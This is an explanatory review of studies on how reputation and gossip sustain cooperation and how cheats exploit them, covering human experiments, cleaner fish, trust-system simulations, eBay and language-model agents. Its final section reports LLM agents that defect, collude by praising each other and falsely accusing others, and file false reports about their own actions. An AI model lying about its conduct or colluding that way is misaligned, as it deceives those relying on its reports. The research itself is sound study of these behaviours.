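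The table gives the share of all 66 pairs that were linked and in which both members meant to cooperate. This share is based on intentions, so the random errors do not lower it directly.

| Link changes | Chance of error | Cooperating pairs | Group's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | None | 25.5% | 56 |
| Slow | 15% | 14.4% | −20 |
| Fast | None | 28.5% | 96 |
| Fast | 15% | 19.8% | 21 |

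Uncertainty about people's records reduced cooperation in both slow groups (p = 0.003) and fast ones (p = 0.024). Faster changes, which gave people more frequent chances to leave, had no statistically significant effect, although several earlier experiments had reported a large one.

Uncertainty made players less willing to punish. In fast groups, they were significantly less likely to cut links with neighbours who had cooperated at most once in the last five rounds, and more likely to offer new links to such people. This leniency was mostly a mistake, because somebody who always tried to cooperate would have such a poor record only about once in 450 times. The same person would, however, have a record with a single defection 39% of the time.

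Some players took advantage of this doubt. When errors were possible, people with highly cooperative records were more likely to defect than people with similar records in the error-free groups. One deliberate defection after a run of good behaviour looks like an error. In the terms of McNally and Jackson's model, the errors give every player some concealment f without any cost d.

### Paying for a better record

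Antonioni and colleagues let some players in a network game pay to inflate their reputations. They recruited 140 students in Lausanne and put them in groups of 20, with each student starting with four neighbours. Each group played two games of 30 rounds. Players saw a score from 0 to 5 for each neighbour and potential partner, equal to the number of times that person had cooperated in the last five rounds. For 60 of the students, the scores were always true. The other 80 could raise their visible score for one round by paying 4 points for each point added. They couldn't tell whether someone else's score had been raised, but they knew that others could raise theirs.

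Overall cooperation was about the same whether or not players could fake their scores. It fell from about 60% to about 50% in the groups with true scores, and the average true score was not significantly different in the groups that could fake them. Antonioni and colleagues divided the players who could fake their scores into two types, using a cutoff they chose themselves. About 60% were "reliable" and rarely bought points. The rest were "cheaters", who bought more than half a point per round on average. Some reliable players defected openly, but cheaters cooperated less on average.

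Most cheaters aimed for a visible score of only about 3, which was enough to keep neighbours from cutting them off. They bought points mainly when their true score was 0 or 1. Their visible scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of reliable players.

Even after paying for their scores, cheaters earned more than reliable players. The cheaters earned about as much as the average student in the groups with true scores, so the reliable players bore nearly all of the loss in earnings. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.271 with true scores and 0.370 with fakeable ones. Total earnings were lower where faking was possible, but the difference was significant only when each group's two games counted as separate observations (p = 0.023). It was not significant for the first game alone (p = 0.189).

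Having many partners can also help a deceiver, who can fool all of them at once with one false score. A cooperator earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10. A player who always defected had a true score of 0 and would have had to spend 12 points a round to display a 3. With four cooperating neighbours, the extra 3 points from each would only have offset the 12 spent, leaving the player no better off than a constant cooperator. With ten, the player would have gained an extra 30 points for the same 12. A good score also attracts new neighbours.

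In the model in Tsvetkova (2021), *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, agents follow simple rules, and accurate public information almost always brings their earnings more closely into line with how much they cooperate.

The cheaters in Lausanne earned more than the others, so their share might have grown if players had gone on copying whoever did best. In McNally and Jackson's lasting mixture, by contrast, deceivers and cooperators earn the same, so neither type spreads. Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, simulated the same game for up to 100 rounds and in larger populations, and found a similar pattern. But they fixed the share of cheaters at half, based on the experiment, so their simulations don't show whether it would have grown.

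### Gossip from one source or several

Most news about people comes from other people rather than from scores shown by a computer. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, studied how such news affects decisions to help. They recruited 132 biology students in Kiel and Vienna, in groups of 12. A donor could pay €1.25 to give another player €2.00. After six rounds, each student saw the full records of three others and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters about each. Donors then made three separate decisions about whether to help the same person, without knowing it was the same person. They saw the person's record for one decision, a single comment for another, and three comments by different writers for the remaining one.

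Students wrote more favourable comments about people who had helped more, and donors helped those people more often. When donors saw three comments about a person, each additional act of past help raised that person's chance of receiving help by about 14 percentage points. The increase was 10 points when donors saw one comment and 9 when they saw the person's actual record. The larger effect of three comments than of the record is surprising, but each estimate rests on only six averages, some from very few students.

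Sommerfeld and colleagues also showed donors preselected comments. Donors mostly followed the majority, helping 71% of the time when two of three comments were positive and 32% when two were negative. Sommerfeld and colleagues conclude that a single false comment has little effect. That holds when the honest comments agree, but when they conflict, the false one decides the majority, which in this experiment meant a difference of 39 percentage points in how often donors helped.

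Donors who read three negative comments still helped about half the time, perhaps because they found such a bad report hard to believe. The group was small and its responses varied widely, so this result may be due to chance. Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiment had any reason to lie.

Gossip also compares well with fines. In an online experiment, 265 people played four rounds of a game with a common pot. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, some could pay to fine another player three times the amount they paid, some could do both, and some could do neither. Players contributed 7.4 points per round when gossip was possible and 6.4 when it wasn't, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.051). The option to fine had no clear overall effect on contributions. Gossip raised earnings from 56 points to 64, while the option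 to fine lowered them from 65 to 55.

The benefits of gossip carried over to a later trust game without it, in which people who had earlier been able to gossip returned 40% of the money they received, compared with 32% for the others. Part of gossip's advantage in earnings comes from the experiment's design, because people could send notes for free but had to pay to impose fines.

### Gossip about rivals

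Samu and Takács gave players a reason to lie. Their 234 students in Budapest played a prisoner's dilemma with the same benefit-to-cost ratio as the running example (b = 1,500 forints, c = 500). From the sixth round on, players could send happy, neutral or sad faces as gossip and privately rate one another from 0 to 100. Each player had five rivals, and every point by which the player's average rating exceeded theirs was worth 20 forints per round under strong competition and 2 under weak competition.

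People gossiped more negatively about rivals, with the odds of a more favourable message about 25% lower than for somebody else. Otherwise, messages generally matched what their subjects had done. Listeners believed them but trusted their own experience more. A positive message raised a person's rating by 7 points and a negative one lowered it by 5, while a partner's cooperation or defection moved it by about 9 either way. Listeners gave little weight to negative messages from people they rated poorly.

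Samu and Takács tested two possible safeguards. In some sessions, listeners could cross-check gossip by asking a second person about the same target. In others, they could send a message back to whoever had just gossiped to them, a simple form of social bonding. Neither safeguard raised cooperation, which averaged 41.8% with no safeguard, 40.3% with bonding and 30.9% with cross-checking.

With cross-checking, players heard less about other people, because the second message about one person could have been about somebody new. Players also used only 74% of their chances to gossip, compared with 95% in the sessions without safeguards. The second report often contradicted the first, and average ratings fell from 48 to 38. Each safeguard was tested in only four sessions, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

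Cooperation rose from 39% in the first five rounds to 52% in the sixth, when players first knew that gossip would follow, then fell to 30% by the end. Yet reputations remained informative, and people who had cooperated more received more cooperation from others. Strong competition, which gave players the greatest incentive to slander rivals, produced more cooperation than weak competition (44% against 32%). A good rating was worth more under strong competition, so players had more reason both to earn one and to damage other people's.

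### Practised deceivers in short games

These experiments measure how ordinary people respond when cheating is one of the options on a screen. Antonioni and colleagues' cheaters needed no skill, because they bought a false score that nobody could detect. A practised deceiver has to deceive convincingly, but may have learned to do it with little effort and can choose victims who are unlikely to check. An experiment that fixes the price of deception can't measure either advantage.

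Victims in the Lausanne experiment were also unusually helpless, because their neighbours had no names or numbers that carried over from one round to the next. A player who suspected a cheat couldn't remember that person, warn others or investigate. People who deal with each other for years can do all three. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how well a crude disguise works, though it may also understate what an expert could do with a better one.

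Rare deceivers are also easy to miss in samples of this size. If one person in a hundred is a practised deceiver, there is a 45% chance that the 80 students who could fake their scores included none. Even a practised deceiver who took part would have had little reason to spend most of a game building trust for a single large fraud, because students earned only about $29 on average for a session of two 30-round games.

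## Can a cheat earn a good reputation in order to exploit it?

An agent's record of honesty predicts what it will do next only if the next temptation resembles the earlier ones. A cheat that earns trust in order to exploit it later has behaved honestly so far, so more reports of its past won't necessarily expose it. The gain from this strategy depends on how much temptations vary, how long the agent expects to stay and how hard it is to start again under a new name.

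### Helping now in order to cheat later

*Indirect reciprocity in asymmetric interactions* (Johnstone and Bshary) modelled the strategy on cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish. Cleaners prefer to bite off the client's mucus and tissue. Many clients can't retaliate in kind, but they can watch how a cleaner treats the client before them and stay away if it bites. Only cleaners have a reputation here, and clients only decide whether to approach.

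In each round, a cleaner meets a random client. If the client approaches, the cleaner either helps, at a cost c to itself, or bites. The gain from biting depends on something clients can't see, such as hunger. It is g₁ when the cleaner is hungry and a smaller amount, g₂, when it isn't. Between rounds, a hungry cleaner stops being hungry with probability s₁, and a sated one becomes hungry with probability s₂. The next client sees a bite with probability q. Finally, L is the harm a bite does to the client, as a multiple of the benefit of being helped. (Johnstone and Bshary use different letters for several of these.)

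Suppose cleaners bite when hungry and help otherwise, and clients approach any cleaner they didn't see biting in the previous round. Clients do best to keep to this rule if

(s₁/s₂)[1 + (1 − s₁ − s₂)q] > L > s₁/(1 − s₁).

If bites do more harm than the upper limit, clients should avoid all cleaners. If they do less than the lower limit, clients should approach even a cleaner they have just seen biting. Cleaners do best to keep to their side if

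g₁ > {[1 + (1 − s₁)q]g₂ + (1 + q)[1 + (1 − s₁ − s₂)q]c}/(s₂q).

A bite taken when the cleaner is hungry must benefit it enough to make up for both the smaller bites it gives up and the help it provides.

With g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0.1, c = 0.05, q = 0.75 and both switching chances at 0.4, the right-hand side of the cleaners' condition is 0.82, so the condition holds, and clients cooperate if L is between 0.67 and 1.15. A cleaner that bit every client would bite in 57% of rounds and earn 0.314 per round. A cleaner that helps when it isn't hungry bites in 34% of rounds but earns 0.325 per round, because its better record gives it more chances to bite when it is hungry. A cleaner that always helped would lose c each time and never recover it.

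Clients are right to use the record, even though it protects them poorly. With these numbers, a cleaner that nobody saw biting helps the next client 53% of the time, while one that was seen biting would help 40% of the time. If L = 1, a client gains 0.07 on average by approaching the first kind and loses 0.2 on average by approaching the second.

More onlookers reduce cheating. When q is below about 0.55, cleaners do better by biting everyone. As q rises from there to 1, the share of rounds with a bite falls from 38% to 31%. But the remaining bites all come when biting is most profitable, and cleaners help only because helping makes those bites possible.

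The strategy works only if temptation changes at a moderate pace. If it never changed, a cleaner would have no better occasion to wait for. If both switching chances were 0.5, observers couldn't use the last round to predict the next. Johnstone and Bshary also point out that the cleaner doesn't need to plan. It may help when full and bite when hungry, and an observer who can't see the hunger may mistake this for forethought. They suggest that domestic cockerels behave similarly. Cockerels call hens to food and let them eat it, but sometimes call when there is no food and mate with the hens that come.

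### Fish that behave better when watched

Two experiments by Bshary and Grutter, in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested the first steps of this account. In one, a client fish could see two cleaners through one-way mirrors. One cleaner was feeding from a model client, while the other mostly ignored its model. Clients spent more than half their time near the feeding cleaner, both in the original test (p = 0.04) and in a repeat the following year (p = 0.02), with 14 clients each time.

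In the other experiment, 24 cleaners ate from plates that carried fish flakes and prawn. Cleaners prefer prawn, so eating it represented biting a client. For half of the cleaners, eating prawn from the first of two plates made both plates disappear, as if an onlooker had seen the bite and left. For the others, only the plate they had eaten from disappeared. Cleaners with a simulated onlooker ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, compared with 1.5 for the others (p < 0.001). The fish had been through several training rounds, and even those with an onlooker usually took the prawn. The result shows that cleaners can learn to behave better when cheating would drive away the next client, but not that they then exploit that client.

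Evidence for exploitation comes mainly from reef fish. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, describe cleaners that stroke small clients with their fins, which relieves stress, and then bite the larger clients that this attracts. To find out when cleaners do this, Binning and colleagues compared fish from two reefs. The crowded reef had 158 clients per 100 square metres, against 53 on the sparse one, and more than three times as many cleaners. They injected some cleaners with the stress hormone cortisol, to mimic a need for more energy, and others with salt water.

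On the crowded reef, cortisol made cleaners stroke small clients more often, and the treated cleaners bit large clients more than small ones. On the sparse reef, cortisol made cleaners bite more in general, and small clients in particular. So cleaners used to many onlookers were more selective about whom they cheated, as one would expect if cheats learn from a dense audience to manage their reputations.

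The difference between the reefs was clearer for biting (p = 0.007) than for stroking (p = 0.049). The difference in biting came mostly from fewer bites to small clients on the crowded reef, so large clients may have been no worse off than usual. The observations were also too short to show whether bites to large clients followed the strokes. With only two reefs, something other than crowding could explain the result.

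### Signals with more than one listener

An audience can also make false signals worthwhile. Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, modelled animals that deceive fairly often but whose listeners still believe them. Earlier models had one signaller and one listener. The New York Times (2006) reports that Rowell and colleagues added a second listener, because a signal meant for one animal often reaches others that can use it against the sender.

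Male green frogs, for example, call to attract females, but rival males listen in and try to intercept them. A male that always courted whoever came would lose mates to these rivals. He can drive them off by sometimes attacking instead, though he occasionally attacks a female. Females still do better to trust the call than to ignore it.

Some small males also lower their croak to sound bigger, and rivals believe them because attacking a strong male by mistake is so dangerous. Suppose a challenger gains 1 by attacking a bluffing weak male and loses 9 by attacking a strong one. It should back down unless more than 90% of deep croaks are bluffs. Listeners can therefore leave a good deal of deception unchallenged because checking is dangerous, whereas in McNally and Jackson's model deception stays limited because its victims get better at spotting it.

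Reeve cautioned that the model still needed detailed experimental tests. The New York Times adds that solitary animals may evolve to be more honest than those that live long lives in large societies. That prediction conflicts with the idea that dense connections keep agents honest, but the frog examples don't test it.

### Cheating when nobody will find out

Some acts of cheating cost no reputation because nobody learns of them. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, asked whether the leading eight can withstand agents that usually follow the rules but sometimes defect in the hope of going unnoticed. Let v be the chance that others discover such a defection. An honest population resists small increases in cheating only if

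bv > c.

With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, others must discover at least a third of defections. This is the earlier threshold for deceivers whose concealment is free, with v in place of q(1 − f). Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta add that the requirement rises once cheating is established, so a population needs better detection to recover than it needed to stay honest. For simple standing and stern judging, v must exceed c/(b(1 − p)) when members already cheat with probability p. That is 44% if they cheat a quarter of the time and 67% if they cheat half of the time. If v is below this threshold, cheating keeps increasing until everyone defects.

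The model gives every defection the same chance of discovery, but real cheats can wait until no one is watching. Suppose others always see 80% of an agent's encounters and never see the rest. The average rate of discovery is far above one third, yet an agent that cheats only in private keeps a perfect record and earns 1.1 per round, while an honest one earns 1.0. If every agent cheated in private, each would earn 0.8. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta give the example of the Yámana of Patagonia, who customarily shared food even with people outside the family. The reported cases of cheating among them occurred when discovery was unlikely, such as when the prey was easy to hide.

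### Building a reputation and spending it

A cheat can profit even when all its actions are visible, if a few bad deals still leave it with a good score. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, analysed a "con-man" that behaves well until its score is high, cheats once, rebuilds the score and cheats again. In one common type of system, the score is roughly the share of past deals that were honest. To maintain a score of T, the con-man needs T/(1 − T) honest deals for each dishonest one, which means 4 for a score of 0.8, 9 for 0.9 and 19 for 0.95. This ratio doesn't rise with repeated cheating, so the con-man can continue indefinitely.

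If an honest deal earns 1.0 and a dishonest one 1.5, four honest deals and one dishonest one earn 5.5 instead of 5.0, a gain of only 10%. If the fifth deal is ten times as large, cheating on it earns 15 instead of 10, and the total rises from 14 to 19, a gain of about 36%. The reputation score is the same in both cases because it counts every deal equally.

A larger fraud may stop the seller from trading under that name again. Suppose a seller with a good record earns 1 a week honestly and could take 20 in a single fraud, after which nobody would buy from it again. If the seller expects to stay in business for 50 weeks, honesty is worth 50 and the fraud 20. If it expects to stay for only 10 weeks, the fraud is worth twice as much as honesty. A seller that knows which week will be its last does best to stay honest until that week and then commit the fraud. Over 100 weeks it would earn 119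 instead of 100, and its first 99 weeks would look the same as an honest seller's.

A new identity changes the comparison, because the fraud no longer ends the seller's income. Suppose it pays a fee P for a new name, spends N weeks building a record at u per week, and then cheats again. Repeating this cycle earns more than steady honesty if the fraud's proceeds F satisfy

F − 1 > P + N(1 − u).

The left side is what the fraud adds to an ordinary week's profit. The right side is the full cost of a new identity, which is the fee plus the income lost while the seller is unknown. The table shows average earnings per week for F = 20. An honest seller with an established name earns 1.00.

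| Time needed to build a record | No fee | Fee of 10 | Fee of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks at full earnings | 2.73 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 10 weeks at half earnings | 2.27 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 40 weeks at half earnings | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

If new names are free and buyers trust newcomers fully, any fraud that brings in more than an ordinary week's profit is worth repeating under a new name. A longer time horizon then stops protecting buyers, because it gives the cheat more time to repeat the fraud.

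### What newcomers pay for other people's frauds

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what a community can do when new names are free. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, and new players replace a share α of the population each round.

If players can't change names, everyone can cooperate. A cheat gains 1 now, but in the next round it must accept being cheated and gets −1 instead of 1. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as the cheat has at least an even chance of still being in the game next round (α ≤ 1/2). If new names are free, the cheat can take one and avoid the punishment. One response is for everybody to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this keeps everyone honest, but a single malicious player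 or a single mistake would end all cooperation.

The sturdier solution is to treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than this. Honest newcomers are therefore treated badly because dishonest ones exist. If a tenth of players are new in each round, and established players cheat each newcomer once while the newcomer cooperates, the community loses about 9% of what full cooperation would produce.

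Friedman and Resnick also cite a press report about online support groups. One group banished a woman who had invented an eating disorder and an abusive partner, and she reappeared in other groups with new stories. In a group for parents of premature babies, a similar deception led members to start checking newcomers, some of whom were put off by the suspicion. Entry fees would let a group trust newcomers at once, but they would exclude honest people for whom membership is worth less than the fee.

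### What eBay sellers do

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked sellers on the auction site eBay. A seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to protect a clean record. Later negative ratings did much less damage and arrived 25% sooner than the first had. Sellers may well try less hard once their record is spoiled.

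Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This could happen if sellers exploited their reputations before leaving, but also if a failing business began to ship late and then closed. Ratings alone can't distinguish the two. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, notes that departing sellers may return under a new identity.

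The earlier version also discusses "buying a reputation", in which users collect good ratings as buyers before they start to sell. In its model, better sellers have more to gain from this, so a seller who does it isn't necessarily a cheat. But paying promptly for a cheap item is weak evidence that someone will deliver an expensive one.

Buying favourable reviews is a more direct route. One study found that an extra half star on the review site Yelp made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. A business with 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars needs ten false five-star reviews to reach 4.0, while one with 200 reviews needs a hundred. Each bought review therefore raises the rating more for businesses with few reviews, which are also the ones that customers know least about.

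Ratings still appear to discipline most sellers. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) examines a change that eBay made in May 2008. Until then, many buyers withheld bad ratings for fear that sellers would rate them badly in return. eBay then allowed sellers to give buyers only positive ratings. Klein and colleagues tracked about 15,000 sellers before and after the change, using a separate system of anonymous star ratings that stayed the same throughout.

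Buyers became significantly more satisfied, and sellers did not leave at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that even poor sellers found it cheaper to improve than to quit. In the earlier models' terms, more honest reporting raised q, and cheats cheated less in response.

This is good evidence about ordinary carelessness and small-scale cheating, but weak evidence about rare, planned fraud. The sample overrepresented large professional sellers, who have the most future income to lose. Rare fraud also has little effect on average ratings. If one seller in 500 started defrauding buyers and its ratings fell from five stars to one, the average across all sellers would fall by less than 0.01 stars.

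### Planned cheating against trust systems

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested planned fraud in a simulated market. Designers of trust systems had usually tested them against sellers that cheat at random, and Kerr and Cohen added sellers that cheat according to a plan. The market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half of the time, and 250 planned cheats. Buyers paid in advance and learned 14 days later whether a seller had cheated them.

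Kerr and Cohen tested five published systems. Buyers in Tran and Cohen's system rely only on their own experience. The Beta system pools everyone's ratings. In Yu and Singh's system and in TRAVOS, buyers start with their own experience and consult other buyers if it is insufficient. Sellers in Basic Trunits must back each sale with units of trust, which they lose if they cheat. The table gives a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so cheating is more profitable than honesty wherever the figure exceeds 100%.

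| System | Cheats at random | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens a new account | Always cheats, and keeps opening new accounts | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 5,573% | 146% |
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 229% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 310% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 263% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 292% | 35% |

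Four of the five systems made random cheating unprofitable, but every system lost to at least two of the three planned strategies. Cheats that ran all three strategies at once through separate accounts earned about 3 to 68 times as much as honest sellers. They didn't need to know which system the market used, because an account whose strategy failed made no sales.

Cheats that patiently built a reputation earned less than cheats that never delivered anything. Under the Beta system and TRAVOS, building a reputation also earned less than honesty, because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. The cheats that never delivered advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, which made honest sellers hard to find. If one honest seller and nine accounts run by the same cheat offer an item, a buyer who knows none of them has a 90% chance of being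 cheated. A cheated buyer learns only to avoid one account, which the cheat is about to abandon.

These buyers were cheated even though they always reported honestly and could all hear one another's reports. TRAVOS did worse than the Beta system against all three plans, partly because it gives weight to a buyer's reports only after that buyer has proved reliable. This would help against liars, but here it slowed the spread of true warnings. TRAVOS buyers with enough experience of a seller also stopped using other buyers' reports, so they had to find out for themselves when a good seller turned bad.

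Several features of the simulation favoured cheats. Cheats made up two thirds of all sellers, and new accounts were free and unlimited. Honest sellers kept only 25% of the price as profit while cheats kept all of it, so a dishonest sale earned four times as much as an honest one, compared with 1.5 times in the running example. The results therefore show that these systems can fail, but not how often they would in a real market. But where margins on honest sales are thin and new accounts are free, a cheat needs few sales to earn more than an honest seller. Under the Beta system, sellers that always cheated made 43% fewer sales than honest ones and earned more than twice the profit.

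## Do language-model agents use gossip to shut out cheats?

The buyers in Kerr and Cohen's market used fixed formulas to decide whom to trust. Language-model agents instead use a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT) to read a description of the situation, choose an action and write any messages. Researchers use these agents to see whether reputation works when agents must decide for themselves what counts as cheating and whom to warn.

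A program runs the game. For each decision, it sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the agent's goal and current role, and any information the agent is allowed to have about its partner. The model replies with an action, often after a short justification, and the program calculates the payoffs. The model doesn't change during the game, so an agent has information about earlier rounds only if the program copies a record of them into the next prompt. Researchers control how much information donors have (q) by choosing which records to include.

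### Accurate records without gossip

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early study, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 12 agents 10 units each. A donor could give any share of its units to a recipient, which received double that amount. The donor saw what share the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what share the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. No pair met twice. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations.

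Cooperation rose over the generations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it declined in all five runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even with Claude, it rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This fits the theory that reputation works only if enough agents cooperate at the start, although five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

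When donors saw only the recipient's last act, the improvement was smaller with Claude and disappeared with Gemini. A longer record can help a donor tell a justified refusal from cheating, which rules such as simple standing require. But Vallinder and Hughes point out that donors also learn more from it about how generous the population is.

Selection may not explain the rise in generosity among Claude agents either. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so generosity might have grown even if survivors had been chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and includes a condition without selection in its own experiment. Agents in the 2024 study could not gossip or falsify records, so the study tests only how they respond to true information.

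### Gossip and the freedom to change partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) added both gossip and changing links. Their system, RepuNet, has 20 agents, some prosocial and others self-interested, that start with no connections. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation and its own in words and scores each from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to gossip and whether to keep the partner as a contact. Agents that hear bad news about a contact can drop that contact, but they can't link to an agent they have never met.

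The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
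| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip caused a drop of only two to four percentage points. Agents that could judge partners from their own experience and choose whom to keep had little need for other agents' reports. The prompts may also have contributed, because regularly having to describe their own reputation may be enough to make agents behave better.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive. Most agents took part, so there may have been little to complain about. But if agents prefer to pass on praise, they will be slow to warn one another about a rare cheat.

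### ALIGN: gossip among strangers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip among agents that never met the same partner twice, so direct experience couldn't replace it. In their system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), nine agents play a donation game in which a donation takes c = 1 from the donor and gives b = 5 to the recipient. Agents alternate between the two roles. In a 36-round game, every pair meets once, and each agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times. The prompt describes every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

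Only the recipient sees what the donor does. The recipient then sends the whole population a message in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Messages stay in a public log, which later donors can read before deciding whether to help.

To work out when this could sustain cooperation, Zhu and colleagues use a discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. A donor who always helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the one after, and so on. The total is

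−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

If a single reported refusal means that nobody ever helps the donor again, defecting earns 0 from then on. Helping therefore pays at least as well as defecting if

γ ≥ c/b.

The threshold is 0.2 with these payoffs, and the main experiments used γ = 0.99. The condition resembles q > c/b because both γ and q reduce the value of future help that depends on a good record.

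The proof assumes that recipients report truthfully. Recipients earn the same whatever they report, so they have no incentive to lie or to be honest. In Számadó and colleagues' simulations, the same indifference let liars multiply by chance until cooperation collapsed. Universal defection is also stable in ALIGN's game, so the theory can't predict which outcome the agents will reach.

### What gossip changed

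Zhu and colleagues tested four chat models and four that they class as reasoning models, which generally work through a problem before answering. The table shows the share of rounds in which donors helped, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The first four rows are the chat models.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0/1 signals, agreed meaning | 0/1 signals, no agreed meaning |
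|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% | 20% |

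None of the four reasoning models ever helped without gossip. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100% across the eight models. The prompts for these results included a hint on how to check whether an agent would gain by departing from a strategy. Without the hint, cooperation with gossip ranged from 46% to 100%. In a two-sided version of the game with five agents, it ranged from 17% to 100%.

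When the prompt announced that the game would end after 36 rounds, cooperation in games with gossip almost vanished among the reasoning models. Game theory predicts this, because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, which makes a good record worthless in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The game described as endless also stopped after 36 rounds, but the agents didn't know it would. Their cooperation depended on believing that there would always be a later round in which they could lose out for not helping.

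Changing the discount factor gave a similar result for some models. DeepSeek's reasoning mode never helped at γ = 0.1, which is below the threshold, but helped in 80% of rounds at γ = 0.5. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 1% to 97%. GPT-4o Mini helped in every round at both values, and in 96% of rounds when it knew the game would end. It helped much less without gossip, so gossip clearly affects it, but it doesn't seem to be weighing future losses against present gains.

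Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the prompt didn't explain what the digits meant, cooperation fell sharply for most models. With o4-mini, for example, it fell from 98% to 20%. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, four models cooperated about as much as with full messages, and the other four cooperated less. Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits can't fully replace language, but the evidence is weak because none of the four declines is much larger than its standard error. The results give stronger evidence that agents need to agree on what a signal means, and ordinary language gives them much of that agreement in advance.

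Gossip, in the form of public reviews, also improved behaviour in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where low-quality goods cost less to make. Sellers using DeepSeek's reasoning mode offered high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. Sellers using GPT-4o Mini rose only from 0% to 13%.

### Defectors, colluders and false self-reports

In one robustness test, Zhu and colleagues planted an agent that always defected and never posted a message. Other agents helped it less as reports of its refusals accumulated, which shows that agents can use gossip to shut out an open defector. With b = 5 and c = 1, donors need to refuse such an agent just over a fifth of the time to make defection unprofitable, compared with a third in the running example.

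The planted agent's silence also made the test easier. When a donor refused to help the planted agent, only that agent saw the refusal, and it posted nothing. Nobody else had to decide whether the refusal was justified, so donors could punish the cheat without risking their reputations.

The next test used two attackers who always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. They could compare the accusations with other messages and their own experience. But in the donation game, two attackers meet only once and only the recipient posts a message, so only one of them can vouch for the other, and only once. Every other agent they refuse to donate to can report them truthfully. A larger group of attackers would have more opportunities to praise its members.

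In a third test, donors could post their own accounts of what they had done, true or false, alongside the recipients' messages. Five models still helped in at least 71% of rounds and reported truthfully at least 88% of the time. With the other three, cooperation fell far below its level with ordinary gossip:

| Model | Cooperation with ordinary gossip | Cooperation when donors also report | Truthful reports by donors |
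|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

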